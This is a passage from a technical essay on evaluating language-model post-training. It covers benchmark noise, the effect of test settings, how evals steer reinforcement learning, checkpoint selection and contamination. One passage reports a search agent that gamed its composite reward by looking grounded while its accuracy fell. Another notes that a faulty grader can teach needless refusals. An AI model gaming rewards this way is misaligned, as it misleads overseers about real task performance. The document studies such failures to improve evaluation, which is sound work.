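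Three total scores also give a poor estimate of the variation. Wang simulated five runs of a 100-question eval and found that estimates of the prediction noise based on the five total scores had about 500 times the variance of estimates based on the results for each question.

### How earlier claims held up

In early 2025, many groups reported that reinforcement learning had improved small reasoning models, often citing AIME 2024 scores. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tested nine models with 20 random seeds each and reported standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between runs. The upper figure is probably a range, because the standard deviation can't exceed 9.1 points on 30 independently answered questions. In their main results, the standard deviation on AIME 2024 is usually between 3 and 7 points, which still makes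 a single run unreliable. They recommend at least ten runs on tests of this size.

They then tested published models under the same conditions, with ten runs for each AIME contest. The models in this table all came from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model, which had been trained on the outputs of a larger one. The ± values are standard deviations between runs.

| Model | AIME 2024 | Gain in standard errors | AIME 2025 | Gain in standard errors |
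|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 28.7 ± 4.8 | | 22.3 ± 5.2 | |
| Open-RS2 | 31.3 ± 7.7 | 0.9 | 22.7 ± 5.6 | 0.2 |
| STILL-3 | 34.7 ± 5.5 | 2.6 | 24.0 ± 6.4 | 0.7 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 ± 4.3 | 3.7 | 27.0 ± 3.7 | 2.3 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 3.2 | 30.3 ± 4.3 | 3.7 |

The gains in standard errors are calculated from the published figures. Averaging ten runs reduces noise, so the standard error of the average is the standard deviation across runs divided by √10. This calculation covers only sampling noise.

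Hochlehnert and colleagues concluded that only DeepScaleR had improved significantly across benchmarks. The Open-RS developers had reported gains of 10 to 15% on several tests, and none of these held up. The table supports the conclusion about Open-RS2, but FastCuRL also improved significantly on both contests, by more than 1.96 standard errors. The paper's opening figure also applies too strict a test by comparing average gains with the spread of single runs of the starting model. STILL-3 and FastCuRL improved on AIME 2024 by more than sampling noise is likely to explain.

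The paper also argues that models trained with reinforcement learning had overfitted to AIME 2024, citing their smaller gains on AIME 2025. The evidence is weak for FastCuRL, which gained 7.6 points on AIME 2024 and 4.7 on AIME 2025, a difference of only about one standard error. It is much clearer for LIMR, a 7-billion-parameter model, which scored 10.0 points higher than its starting model on AIME 2024 but 0.9 points lower on AIME 2025.

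Some of the larger gains came from applying reinforcement learning to base models. Oat-Zero raised a 7-billion-parameter maths model's score on MATH500 from 64.3 to 79.4, although the developer's own instruction-tuned version scored 82.9. Fine-tuning on the reasoning of stronger models did well on both AIME sets. OpenThinker, which was trained this way, scored 30.5 and 26.0, while the instruction-tuned model it came from scored 12.3 and 7.3.

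Later results show that this sceptical conclusion applied to particular training runs, not to reinforcement learning in general. The longer Olmo 3 run improved scores on both AIME contests, and Chen Yang's test of the 1.5-billion-parameter ProRL model found a gain of 11.4 points on 1,060 problems. With that many problems, the standard error of the gain would be at most about 2.2 points, even in an unpaired comparison.

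Small evals can also mislead a researcher choosing between experiments. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes an eval whose ranking changed when Verma expanded it from 36 samples to 500. If two agents have true success rates of 45% and 55% and their results are independent, standard errors imply that the worse one will score higher on 36 samples about 20% of the time, but on 500 samples less than once in 1,000 comparisons. Ranking more than two agents creates more chances for a reversal.

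### Repeating the training

A significant difference between two checkpoints' scores shows that one checkpoint is better. It doesn't show that the method used to train it is better, because another run of the same method would produce a different checkpoint. To compare methods, a team has to run each one more than once, which is expensive when a single run takes weeks.

Researchers who repeat training runs usually work with small models. For example, *On-Policy Self-Training* (2026) describes a method in which a model learns from its own outputs, and repeats the training with three seeds on Gemma 4 E2B. The standard deviation across seeds was at most 1.2 points on any benchmark, well below the method's gains. On GPQA Diamond, 1 point is only two questions.

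*Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) reports a standard deviation of 0.3 points over three training runs. Repeating only the evaluation of finished checkpoints on AIME 2024, with 32 attempts per problem, gave standard deviations of 0.7 to 1.2 points. Three training runs are too few to conclude that randomness in training affects scores less than randomness in sampling. If results follow a normal distribution, a measured standard deviation of 0.3 from three runs is compatible with a true value from about 0.16 to 1.9.

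The effect of the training seed also depends on the eval. Wang compared pairs of models that differed only in their training seeds. On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, the score differences were significant more often than chance would predict. On HellaSwag, where a model picks the most plausible continuation of a passage, they were significant less often.

### Settings that shift the score

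Adding questions, attempts or training runs reduces random variation but not the effect of test settings, so two teams using different settings can each measure a model's score precisely and still get different results. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that the developers of 21 open models had tested them on AIME 2024 with temperatures from 0 to 0.7, limits from 3,000 to 32,768 tokens per answer, and 1 to 64 attempts per problem.

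Besides the harness example from the ARC-AGI-3 report, Lambert's lecture gives three striking cases of how much settings can matter.

| Setting | Effect | Lambert's source |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt format | A mismatch can lower a score from 60% to nearly 0 | *The Prompt Report*, a 2024 survey by Schulhoff and colleagues |
| Inference engine | Successful tool calls by Kimi K2 rose from below 20% to 99.9% after three bug fixes | A postmortem from vLLM, the software that ran the model |
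| Timeouts | GPT-5.2 gained 6 to 15 points on Terminal-Bench 2 with limits three to five times as long | A slide credited to Florian Brand, with no report named |

The first two, like the harness example, are extreme cases, so they show what can go wrong but not how large the effects usually are. More systematic comparisons mostly found smaller effects.

**Prompts and answer extraction.** A grader has to find the final answer before it can check it. Lambert points out that one popular maths dataset trains models to put the answer in a box, while another trains them to write "The answer is:". A program that looks for only one of these formats will reject correct answers in the other. Ettinger and colleagues therefore wrote a shared set of patterns that recognises many formats, and removed the model's reasoning before grading.

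Hochlehnert and colleagues compared two evaluation harnesses that differ in their prompts and answer extraction. On AIME 2024, one model scored 26.6 in both harnesses, while another scored 22.2 in one and 17.7 in the other. With only three runs in each, that gap is about 1.7 standard errors and might be noise. Leaving out a model's chat template, the format it was trained to receive requests in, lowered scores more consistently.

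**Token limits.** A low limit penalises models that reason at length. In the *Consensus* paper, a stricter limit of 3,072 tokens lowered the starting model's score on another maths contest from 66.0 to 57.3 and the trained model's from 76.5 to 69.2. The trained model stayed ahead, and its lead grew from 10.5 to 11.9 points.

**Temperature.** Hochlehnert and colleagues found that varying the temperature between 0 and 1 could change a model's average score by up to 15 points. Higher temperatures tended to give better scores but more variation between runs. Ettinger and colleagues found that the output of reasoning models quickly degenerates at low temperatures.

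Ettinger and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6 and a limit of 32,768 tokens for every model, though they acknowledge that some models would do better with a higher limit. Hochlehnert and colleagues instead recommend finding the best temperature for each model and using it for all tasks. This is fairer to models that need unusual settings, but choosing the best of several settings on the test questions favours lucky results. Choosing the temperature on a separate set of questions would avoid this.

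**Processors.** Hochlehnert and colleagues ran the same models on five computing clusters, and average scores on AIME 2024 differed by up to 8 points for one model and 6 for another. Some of this was probably sampling noise. If each average came from ten runs, as was standard in their experiments, the best and worst of five averages would typically differ by 4 or 5 points even on identical machines. The choice of processor could plausibly have a real effect too, because small numerical differences can change one token and then the rest of a long answer, but AIME 2024's 30 questions are too few to measure that effect well.

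### Time, memory and the agent harness

An agent's work depends on its computer much more than a written answer does. If the machine runs out of memory while compiling a program, the agent may fail a task that it would otherwise have solved. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 differed by 6 points between the setups with the most and the fewest resources. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time. The top models on coding leaderboards often differ by less than 6 points.

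ZenML's *Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evaluations* (2026) summarizes a study that used six setups. According to the summary, providing up to three times a task's specified resources mainly prevented failures unrelated to the agent's ability. Resources beyond that helped agents solve tasks they couldn't solve before. A strict limit therefore adds spurious failures, while a very generous one makes the tasks easier. Neither setting is simply correct, so a score is hard to interpret unless the developer reports the limits.

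Terminal-Bench 4.0 uses Anthropic's method to set time, processor and memory limits. Its developers first ran the tasks with far more resources than necessary, then chose limits that didn't affect the final results. Version 4.0 has fewer timeouts and errors than version 3.0. Most of the remaining errors occur because a model refuses the task or exceeds its token limit.

The agent harness can matter even more. Epoch AI reports Terminal-Bench results for combinations of model and harness, because the same model can score differently in Claude Code, Codex CLI or another harness. Lambert adds that companies train their models in their own harnesses, so testing a model in a different one can underestimate its ability.

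A team comparing its own checkpoints can hold all these settings constant, for example with a tool such as olmo-eval. That makes the ranking trustworthy only if the settings affect every model in the same way. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Linderman and Re) reports defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Fixing them raised the scores of 19 agents by up to 12 points but left the ranking largely intact, with a rank correlation of 0.958 between the old and new orders. Even with a correlation that high, agents with similar scores can change places.

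Changing the harness can reverse which of two models scores higher. On CORE-Bench, Opus 4.1 scored 9 points higher than the newer Opus 4.5 in the benchmark's own harness, but 36 points lower in Claude Code.

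## How evals steer reinforcement learning experiments

A full reinforcement learning run can take weeks, so teams first try most ideas on a small model or in a short run. They use evals to decide which ideas deserve more computing time. A careful experiment goes through these steps:

1. Change one thing, such as a dataset or the reward, and keep everything else as it was in the baseline run.
2. Train a small model for a limited number of steps, while watching the reward, the length of the answers and how much they vary.
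3. Score validation prompts at intervals, and run the development suite on selected checkpoints.
4. Compare the results with the baseline question by question, and read transcripts where they differ.
5. If the change helps, repeat the experiment at a larger scale.
6. Open the held-out suite once all the decisions are final.

### Testing one change at a time

Ettinger and colleagues developed the Olmo 3 recipe on models with 7 billion parameters or fewer, then applied it to the 32-billion-parameter model. Even on small models, reinforcement learning was too slow for them to test every combination of data and settings, so they trained on one dataset at a time and tracked eval scores over the first 500 to 1,000 steps. They tested algorithm changes mainly on maths problems, and occasionally trained on a full mixture to check that the datasets still worked together. They used the same mixture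 for the larger model because they lacked the time and compute to develop another.

One experiment tested whether preference tuning was still worth doing before reinforcement learning (RL). Two versions of the 7-billion-parameter model, one with preference tuning and one without, each went through 1,000 steps of RL.

| Training stages | Average of ten evals | AIME 2025 | GPQA | LiveCodeBench | IFEval |
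|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 70.1 | 57.6 | 45.8 | 67.8 | 77.9 |
| Fine-tuning, RL | 71.9 | 62.4 | 42.7 | 70.7 | 82.8 |
| Fine-tuning, preference tuning | 72.7 | 62.7 | 48.6 | 75.1 | 75.9 |
| Fine-tuning, preference tuning, RL | 74.1 | 64.2 | 50.2 | 73.4 | 82.3 |

The version with preference tuning finished 2.2 points higher on average, so the team kept that stage. A third of the lead came from GPQA, the noisiest eval in the suite, but this version also led on seven of the other nine.

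The comparison changed both the starting model and the training problems, because before each run the team had removed the problems that the starting model already solved in more than five of eight attempts. To separate the two effects, the team also trained the version without preference tuning on the other version's problems. It performed about as well as it had on its own problems, so the starting model probably explains the gap.

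RL also lowered the better version's LiveCodeBench score from 75.1 to 73.4, a drop about four times the typical difference between two runs of the same model. The score was back up to 75.2 in the finished 7-billion-parameter model.

The effect of a change can also depend on the rest of the recipe. Khatri and colleagues found that computing the model's last layer at higher numerical precision raised one recipe's predicted maximum pass rate from 52% to 61%. When they removed this fix from their finished recipe, an 8-billion-parameter model did almost as well. They kept the fix because it still helped a larger model.

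### Watching the run

The training system records several signals at every step, with almost no extra computation. In the RL run for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, the reward rose in every domain, most steadily for instruction following and most slowly for code. The answers first became slightly shorter, then slowly longer.

Teams also watch entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. When entropy is very low, the model's attempts at a problem are nearly identical, so it learns little from comparing them. But entropy is a poor substitute for an eval. Khatri and colleagues compared runs with batch sizes of 768 and 2,048. Entropy fell along nearly the same path in both, yet the run with larger batches did much better on outside benchmarks throughout.

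The share of answers that hit the length limit was a more useful warning sign. At a batch size of 768, training usually became unstable when this share reached 10 to 15%, and performance didn't recover without intervention. With the final recipe, the share stayed below 5% for more than 90% of the run.

A rising reward can accompany a falling eval score. Verma trained an agent to answer questions by searching, with a reward that added up five terms:

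reward = F1 + w₁ × grounding − w₂ × cost − w₃ × repetition − w₄ × invalid calls

F1 measures how closely the agent's answer matches the correct one, on a scale from 0 to 1. The grounding term rewards answers that use words from the retrieved passages. The other terms penalise too many searches, repeated searches and malformed tool calls.

Reward and accuracy rose together at first. At step 500, the agent gave exactly the right answer to about 26.8% of held-out questions. By step 1,000, the reward had reached about 0.50, but accuracy had fallen to 19.9%. The run collapsed at step 1,302, with answers that hit the length limit. Doubling the limit didn't prevent another collapse at step 1,416. Elsewhere in the book, Verma describes the reward as climbing for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell, which leaves out the early rise in accuracy.

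The agent could raise its reward by looking well grounded and searching sparingly, even when its answers were wrong. Verma therefore changed the formula so that the extra terms count only to the extent that the answer is right:

reward = F1 + F1 × σ(F1) × (the other four terms)

Here σ is the logistic function, which equals 0.5 when F1 is 0 and 0.73 when F1 is 1. A completely wrong answer now gets no reward for grounding, and according to Verma the exploitation stopped. The change also removes the penalties from wrong answers, including the penalty for wasteful searching.

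### Choosing a checkpoint

Evaluation used up to a fifth of the compute for developing the Olmo 3 recipe, partly because reasoning models write long answers. In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, each validation check required 16,000 answers, while the 100 training steps between checks produced 76,800. The compute that evaluation requires is one reason to check validation prompts often but run a full suite less often.

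Ettinger and colleagues fine-tuned the 32-billion-parameter model with four learning rates in parallel for 36 hours. They spent another 12 hours evaluating the results, combining checkpoints and confirming their choice. They used the evaluation suite to select candidates, then gave each one a "vibe-test", a set of informal questions meant to reveal problems that the scores might miss. The final model was a weighted average of the parameters of two checkpoints from runs with different learning rates.

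Much of the software for reinforcement learning leaves the choice of checkpoint to the team. Zhang and colleagues reviewed 14 training frameworks and found that 13 could evaluate a model's abilities, but only five could use the results to select or accept a checkpoint. None had a mechanism for auditing risks, such as behaviour that worsened while capability scores improved.

Which method wins a comparison can depend on the metric and on when the team measures it. Verma compared four ways to stabilise the training of a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. One method, COMBO, had the best validation accuracy at step 40. Another, GSPO, reached the highest training reward within 100 steps, but COMBO never completed all 100. Verma advises choosing the metric and the number of steps before the comparison starts, and preferring a held-out metric to the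 training reward.

Comparing two checkpoints question by question also helps the team choose which transcripts to read first. The most informative are from tasks that only one checkpoint passes. They may show that a failure has nothing to do with learning. For example, Verma's search agent kept failing questions that required several searches because it ran out of turns. Raising the limit to four turns improved accuracy on those questions by about 15 points.

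Transcripts can also reveal differences between agents with the same score. Verma describes two equally accurate versions of the search agent. One answered from its search results, while the other ignored the search tool and answered from memory. The second would be much less useful for questions about anything it hadn't memorised.

### Weighing gains against losses

Most changes help on some evals and hurt on others. When Ettinger and colleagues were choosing data for supervised fine-tuning, they started with 100,000 reasoning examples and added as many as 100,000 of another kind. They trained an OLMo 2 checkpoint on each combination. The table shows some of the results.

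| Training data | Average of nine evals | IFEval | AlpacaEval | HumanEvalPlus | MBPP | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base mixture | 39.2 | 35.7 | 19.0 | 35.4 | 34.7 | 74.6 |
| With instruction-following data | 45.9 | 70.4 | 34.2 | 25.0 | 33.9 | 74.5 |
| With chat data | 44.2 | 48.8 | 38.5 | 28.7 | 38.4 | 74.0 |
| With Synthetic 2 | 47.3 | 53.4 | 26.9 | 39.6 | 39.7 | 82.0 |
| With Nemotron code instead of the base code | 34.5 | 26.6 | 16.6 | 22.6 | 26.2 | 74.4 |

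The instruction-following data nearly doubled the IFEval score, but the HumanEvalPlus score fell by 10.4 points. HumanEvalPlus has only 164 problems, so Wang's rule of thumb gives a standard error of about 3.6 points for the difference. The drop is nearly three times that, so it is probably real. But MBPP, another coding test, fell by only 0.8 points, so the damage may not extend to coding in general. Neither drop is visible in the average score, which rose by 6.7 points, 3.9 of them from IFEval.

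The team kept the instruction-following data. It made up as much as half of the training examples in the experiment but only about a tenth of the final mixture, which also contained about 670,000 coding examples. After fine-tuning on that mixture, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 scored 77.9 on IFEval and 88.2 on HumanEvalPlus. These scores aren't directly comparable with the experiment's because the starting model was different, but the team clearly didn't have to choose between instruction following and coding, despite the drop in performance in the small experiment.

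Ettinger and colleagues included at least some of every dataset they tested because each generally helped on at least one eval. That is an easy standard to meet, since a useless dataset that was equally likely to raise or lower each of nine scores would raise at least one of them 99.8% of the time. For example, replacing the base code data with Nemotron's lowered both coding scores and improved only GPQA, by 2.0 points, which is within the noise. The final mixture still included about 114,000 Nemotron examples. However, the test shows only that Nemotron's data was worse than the base code data, not that adding it would do harm.

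Longer reinforcement learning posed a similar choice. The team first released the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model after 750 steps, then continued to 2,300.

| Eval | 750 steps | 2,300 steps | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFBench | 47.6 | 68.1 | +20.5 |
| Safety | 68.8 | 83.6 | +14.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 72.5 | 78.1 | +5.6 |
| BigBenchHard | 89.8 | 88.6 | −1.2 |
| AlpacaEval | 74.2 | 69.1 | −5.1 |

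Across the sixteen evals in the suite, which don't include safety, the average gain was 2.2 points. More than half of it came from IFBench, which the team had kept unseen and so couldn't properly use to make the choice. Without IFBench, the average gain is about 1.0 point. It drops to 0.6 if the six areas are weighted equally, because the suite has four maths tests and only one chat test. An unweighted average therefore counts maths four times as much as chat, even if nobody decided that maths matters more.

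The loss in chat quality is unlikely to be noise. When Ettinger and colleagues trained their 32-billion-parameter Instruct model, which answers without long reasoning, RL raised its AIME 2025 score from 23.3 to 57.9 and lowered its AlpacaEval score from 69.7 to 59.8. Whether the gain in math is worth the loss in chat quality depends on what the model is for. They designed the Instruct model for everyday chat, so they could accept a larger loss in chat quality in the reasoning model.

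A team can settle such questions in advance by choosing a main score and setting a limit on how far the others may fall. The longer Olmo 3 run passes a rule that accepts any gain in the average but fails one that rejects any drop of more than 3 points.

### Predicting a long run from a short one

Small experiments can favour changes that help early but reach a lower maximum. To estimate where a run is heading, Khatri and colleagues fit a curve to its pass rate on validation prompts:

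R_C − R_0 = (A − R_0) × 1 / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here C is the computing time in GPU-hours, R_0 is the pass rate at the start and R_C is the pass rate after C hours. A is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches. C_mid is the computing time at which the run has made half of its total gain, and B determines how steeply the curve rises.

To fit the curve, Khatri and colleagues try ceilings from 0.450 to 0.800 in steps of 0.005 with each of 100 values of C_mid, find the best B for each pair, and keep the combination with the smallest squared errors. They leave out roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours, when the pass rate rises quickly and doesn't follow the curve. When they trained one recipe three times, the estimated ceiling varied by at most 0.015 in either direction, so they treat differences within 0.02 as noise.

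The table gives their estimates for four versions of the recipe. The last column, calculated from the formula, shows how much of its eventual gain each run would have made after 8,000 GPU-hours.

| Version | Ceiling A | B | C_mid | Share of gain at 8,000 GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.610 | 1.92 | 2,542 | 90% |
| Longer answers, up to 32,000 tokens | 0.645 | 1.89 | 11,272 | 34% |
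| Batch size of 2,048 | 0.645 | 1.70 | 10,909 | 37% |
| Larger model (Llama 4 Scout) | 0.710 | 1.65 | 4,242 | 74% |

At 8,000 GPU-hours, the standard version would look better than the one with longer answers. But the curves predict that the version with longer answers will overtake it, and it did when Khatri and colleagues trained for longer.

In their largest test, they fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run and continued training to 100,000, and the pass rate closely followed the prediction. This was an easier test than it sounds, because the curve was already flattening. By the formula, the run had made 93% of its eventual gain by 50,000 hours and 98% by 100,000, a difference of at most about 3 percentage points in the pass rate. The choice of formula still mattered. A power law, which is usually used for initial training, predicted a ceiling of 1.0 when fitted to the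 same data, while the actual curve levelled off near 0.65.

The method works only if training remains stable. A recipe based on DeepSeek's became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours, and no one could have predicted this from its earlier scores. The forecast is also for new prompts from the training source, so a team still has to check whether the gains carry over to the development suite.

### Which problems improve

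A scaling curve predicts the average pass rate but not which problems the model will learn to solve. In *What Will Post-Training Fix?*, Duan (2026) found that separate training runs from the same starting model tend to improve on the same problems. The study covered 18 runs, most of them by other groups, with eight starting from one 1.5-billion-parameter model and ten from another. Duan tested them on competition maths, focusing on problems that the starting model solved at least once but in fewer than about 10% of its attempts.

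To measure agreement, Duan split the runs into two halves, averaged the gain on each problem within each half, and correlated the two sets of averages. Averages over all the runs are more reliable than averages over half of them, so Duan adjusted the correlation upwards with the formula that the RAR² method uses for averaged verdicts. The square root of the result is the noise ceiling, the highest correlation we can expect any prediction to have with the average gains. For runs from independent groups, the ceiling was 0.89 for one starting model and 0.90 for the other. With eight runs, a ceiling of 0.90 means the two halves correlated at about 0.68.

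Any single run was much less predictable. The pattern common to all runs explained only 28% of the variation in one run's gains for the first starting model and 36% for the second. Sampling noise explained another 5 to 7%, and the rest was specific to the run. The pattern also differed between the starting models, whose average gains correlated at only 0.25. So what a run improves depends heavily on the starting model, not just on how hard the problems are.

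Duan then tested several ways of predicting a new run's gains. The table shows how strongly each prediction correlated with the actual gains.

| Prediction based on | First starting model | Second starting model |
|---|---|---|
| One existing checkpoint from another group of runs | 0.52 | 0.34 |
| How often a larger model solves each problem | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| The best single signal from the starting model | 0.36 | 0.17 |
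| All the signals available before training | 0.33 | 0.17 |

Some of the checkpoint's advantage came from the way Duan calculated gains. If the starting model scores low on a problem by chance, every trained model seems to improve on it. When Duan estimated the starting pass rate separately for the two runs, the checkpoint's correlation fell to 0.37 for the first model and 0.28 for the second. The checkpoint still did better than the other predictions by 0.07 to 0.12.

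If a model trained on a new dataset improves on the same hard problems as models from other runs, the dataset may not be the cause. A team comparing results question by question therefore learns more by comparing the model with another trained model than with the starting model alone. The evidence so far covers two small models and one subject.

### Software for running the loop

*olmo-eval* (2026) introduces a tool from Ai2, the research institute behind Olmo, for comparing checkpoints during development. The tool lines up two checkpoints' results on the same questions, so a team can see where the model improved or got worse. It also reports a standard error and a minimum detectable effect for each score. Because the tool keeps the task separate from the harness, a team can, for example, run the same questions with and without a search tool.

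Harbor, another open tool, is mainly for running and publishing agent benchmarks. It runs every task inside a container, an isolated copy of the software environment. This makes results easier to reproduce but takes more computing resources. olmo-eval runs simple questions directly and uses containers only for tasks that need isolation. According to Ai2, Harbor also requires more checks before a team can add a benchmark, which makes sense for a public test but slows daily experiments.

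The verifiers library, from the company Prime Intellect, packages tasks, a harness and a scoring rule as one environment that works for both training and testing. A team therefore has to build and debug the environment only once. Using the same tools and answer format for both also makes a low score less likely to reflect an unfamiliar setup.

When training and testing share environments, they can also share mistakes. If a faulty grader has taught the model to refuse every login, an eval with the same grader will count those refusals as successes, even on new tasks. Verma noticed the falling accuracy because the eval checked for exact answers instead of using the agent's reward formula. A team that shares environments therefore needs some evals with independently written graders, as well as separate tasks for training and testing.

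### Agents that run the experiments

AI agents can now carry out the whole loop on small models. In *AutoTrainess*, Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) built an agent that plans an experiment, prepares data, trains a model, evaluates it and records what it learned for the next round. After each evaluation, the agent reviews 15 of the model's answers, chosen at random, and classifies the main failures as problems with the data, the training or how it ran the model.

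PostTrainBench gives an agent ten hours and one GPU to improve a base model's score on a given benchmark. It uses four base models and seven benchmarks. With GPT-5.4, AutoTrainess scored 26.94, compared with 23.21 for GPT-5.4 using only a command line. The base models scored 7.53 before post-training. The original developers' post-trained versions scored 51.14, but those developers weren't limited to ten hours on one GPU.

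When Yu and colleagues removed the agent's evaluation instructions and scripts, the share of evaluation commands that failed rose from 7.6% to 22.8%, and the score on one base model, Qwen3-4B, fell from 32.6 to 24.0. Removing the training tools lowered the score to 20.2. Both scores are below the 26.7 that the agent got with just a command line, so the parts may work well only together, or the scores may vary a lot between runs.

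The full system kept only seven improvements from 111 rounds of training and evaluation, or about one in every 16 rounds. It evaluated each round on the same benchmark it was trying to improve on, so some of the gains may be specific to that benchmark.

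## Contamination and overfitting to the development suite

An eval score predicts performance on new tasks only if the eval is independent of how the team made the model. The AutoTrainess agent used the same benchmark to choose among its training rounds and to measure the result, so the benchmark was not independent. An eval also stops being independent when the training data contain its questions and answers, or tasks built to resemble it.

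Memorising an answer doesn't help a model with the next question. Practice on similar tasks teaches a real skill, though it may be narrow, as it was when the Olmo 3 team trained a model only on IFEval-style prompts. Choosing checkpoints by score favours lucky ones, and that luck doesn't carry over to a new test.

Training on similar tasks is sometimes reasonable. Many benchmarks come with an official set of training questions, and Lambert says the sets for MATH and GSM8K are high-quality data. A laboratory that doesn't use these evals to track its progress has good reason to train on those questions. But its scores on the evals would then be a poor basis for comparing it with a laboratory that didn't train on them.

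### The luck of the best checkpoint

Suppose a team has 20 checkpoints that would all score 70% on an unlimited supply of questions, and its eval has a standard error of 1 point. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the highest of the 20 measured scores is on average 1.87 standard errors above the true value. The team picks a checkpoint that scored about 71.9% but would score about 70% on a new test.

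| Equally good checkpoints | Average overstatement of the best one, in points |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 1.2 |
| 20 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 2.5 |

The overstatement grows slowly with the number of checkpoints but in direct proportion to the standard error. On a small agent eval with a standard error of 4 points, the highest-scoring of 20 checkpoints would look 7.5 points better than it is.

Real checkpoints usually differ in ability, so choosing the best one does some good. Let σ be the standard error and τ the standard deviation of the checkpoints' true scores. For the best of 20, the averages are

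true advantage = 1.87 × τ² / √(σ² + τ²)

overstatement = 1.87 × σ² / √(σ² + τ²)

If σ and τ are both 1 point, the winner scores 2.6 points above the average checkpoint, and half of that lead, 1.3 points, is real. The team is right to keep this checkpoint but shouldn't report its winning score.

Choosing checkpoints by their average score on a broad suite reduces the problem. Ettinger and colleagues published the run-to-run variation for 14 evals, which implies that the average of all 14 should vary by only about 0.18 points. The best of 20 equally good checkpoints would then score about 0.3 points too high. That estimate leaves out any gain a checkpoint gets because it happens to suit the suite's questions.

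### Searching the training data

The simplest way to find leaked questions is to look for text that appears in both the eval and the training data. For post-training, Ettinger and colleagues split each eval question into overlapping sequences of eight words. If at least half of these sequences also appeared in a training example, they removed the example. A 27-word question has 20 such sequences, so ten matches were enough to remove an example. To avoid false matches, they ignored common phrases and, in maths data, sequences made up mostly of single characters.

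This search finds only close copies. Changing the 8th and 16th words of the 27-word question breaks 16 of its 20 sequences, and the example stays in the training data. A translation would probably share no sequences.

Even so, the search helped the Tülu 3 team find popular open datasets that overlapped with evals. Lambert lists three, including NuminaMath, which overlapped with MATH, and Evol-CodeAlpaca, which overlapped with the coding test HumanEval.

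The Olmo 3 team wrote a separate tool, decon, for midtraining, a late part of the initial training that uses about 100 billion tokens of selected data. Decon samples word sequences from each document at regular intervals. When a sequence matches an eval, decon checks how far the match extends in both directions. The first version failed on two reading tests, SQuAD and DROP. It failed on DROP because the test asks short questions about a passage, so the final version compares questions, answers and passages separately.

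Much of the leakage was obvious once the team looked. Some public datasets contained complete validation or test sets. Flan, for example, consists of benchmark questions that its developers put into templates.

### What the leaked data did to Olmo 3's scores

To measure the effect, Ettinger and colleagues trained two models on 100 billion tokens each, one with the leaked material and one without it.

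| Benchmark | Effect of leaving the leaked material in |
|---|---|
| DROP, SQuAD, Minerva (maths) | Substantially higher scores |
| SQuAD in multiple-choice form | None, because both models scored near the ceiling |
| DeepSeek LeetCode (programming) | None, because both models scored near zero |
| GSM8K | A lower score, although the whole benchmark had leaked |

The developers of Marin, another open model, had seen the same GSM8K result and gave a plausible explanation. The leaked copies had a different format from the eval, so the model may have learned a way of answering that didn't suit the test. With only one run of each kind, a small difference could also be due to chance.

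The higher scores don't prove that the model had memorised answers. Along with the test questions, the team removed the benchmarks' official training questions, including more than 60,000 from DROP, so the model trained with them also had far more practice with that kind of question.

### Testing a finished model for leaks

Most companies don't publish their training data, so outsiders have to look for signs of memorisation in the model's answers. One method is to alter the questions. Li and colleagues changed the numbers in competition problems so that the reasoning stayed the same but a memorised answer would be wrong. They also gave the models 16 attempts at each of three paraphrases. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model often solved a problem in one wording but failed every attempt at another. This happened with 51% of the problems it solved in at least one wording, compared with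 6% for the released Qwen3 model.

A high figure can result from a low success rate alone. A model with a 5% chance of success on each attempt would fail all 16 attempts at a paraphrase 44% of the time, even if the wording had no effect. The low figure is more informative because it shows that the released model's success didn't depend on one familiar wording.

Finding no sign of a leak is weak evidence that there was none. Li and colleagues deliberately overfitted models to known problems, then tested existing methods for detecting whether a problem had been in the fine-tuning data. Even then, the methods had limited sensitivity.

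OpenAI tried a more direct approach in its audit of SWE-bench Verified, whose flawed tests had already made the scores hard to interpret. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one required a parameter called edit_only, which the task description didn't explicitly ask for. The model's reasoning mentioned that this parameter might have been added around version 4.1 of Django, the web framework the task came from.

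OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about every task in the benchmark. GPT-5 had the task description, the original fix and the tests, and could change its approach over 15 turns. A judge model rated how much each answer revealed, and another checked that GPT-5 hadn't given too much away. All three models reproduced details of at least some tasks:

- GPT-5.2 received part of a bug report about missing usernames and reproduced the fix, including a check for missing passwords that the hint didn't mention.
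- Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and method that a fix had changed, and quoted a comment from the code word for word.
- Gemini 3 Flash received only a task's ID and gave details of the bug report, the corrected pattern for valid usernames and the line numbers of the change.

This is strong evidence that the models had seen these fixes. But OpenAI published only hand-checked examples, not the share of tasks each model remembered, so nobody can calculate from those examples how many points the leaks added. The models may have learned the fixes from the projects' public code and release notes instead of from the benchmark, which would make the score just as unreliable.

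OpenAI recommends protecting published tasks with passwords and marking them with canary strings, unusual pieces of text that let developers filter the tasks out of training data. It also favours privately written tasks, such as those in GDPval. Private tasks are less likely to leak but more expensive. Fresh problems avoid contamination for a while, because a model can't have memorised problems from a contest held after its training ended.

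### Random rewards that raised maths scores

In June 2025, Shao, Li and colleagues reported a result in *Spurious Rewards* that cast doubt on many reinforcement learning experiments. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter maths model popular with researchers, using five different rewards. Before training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH.

| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
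|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing in particular: each attempt had a 50% chance | 21.4 |
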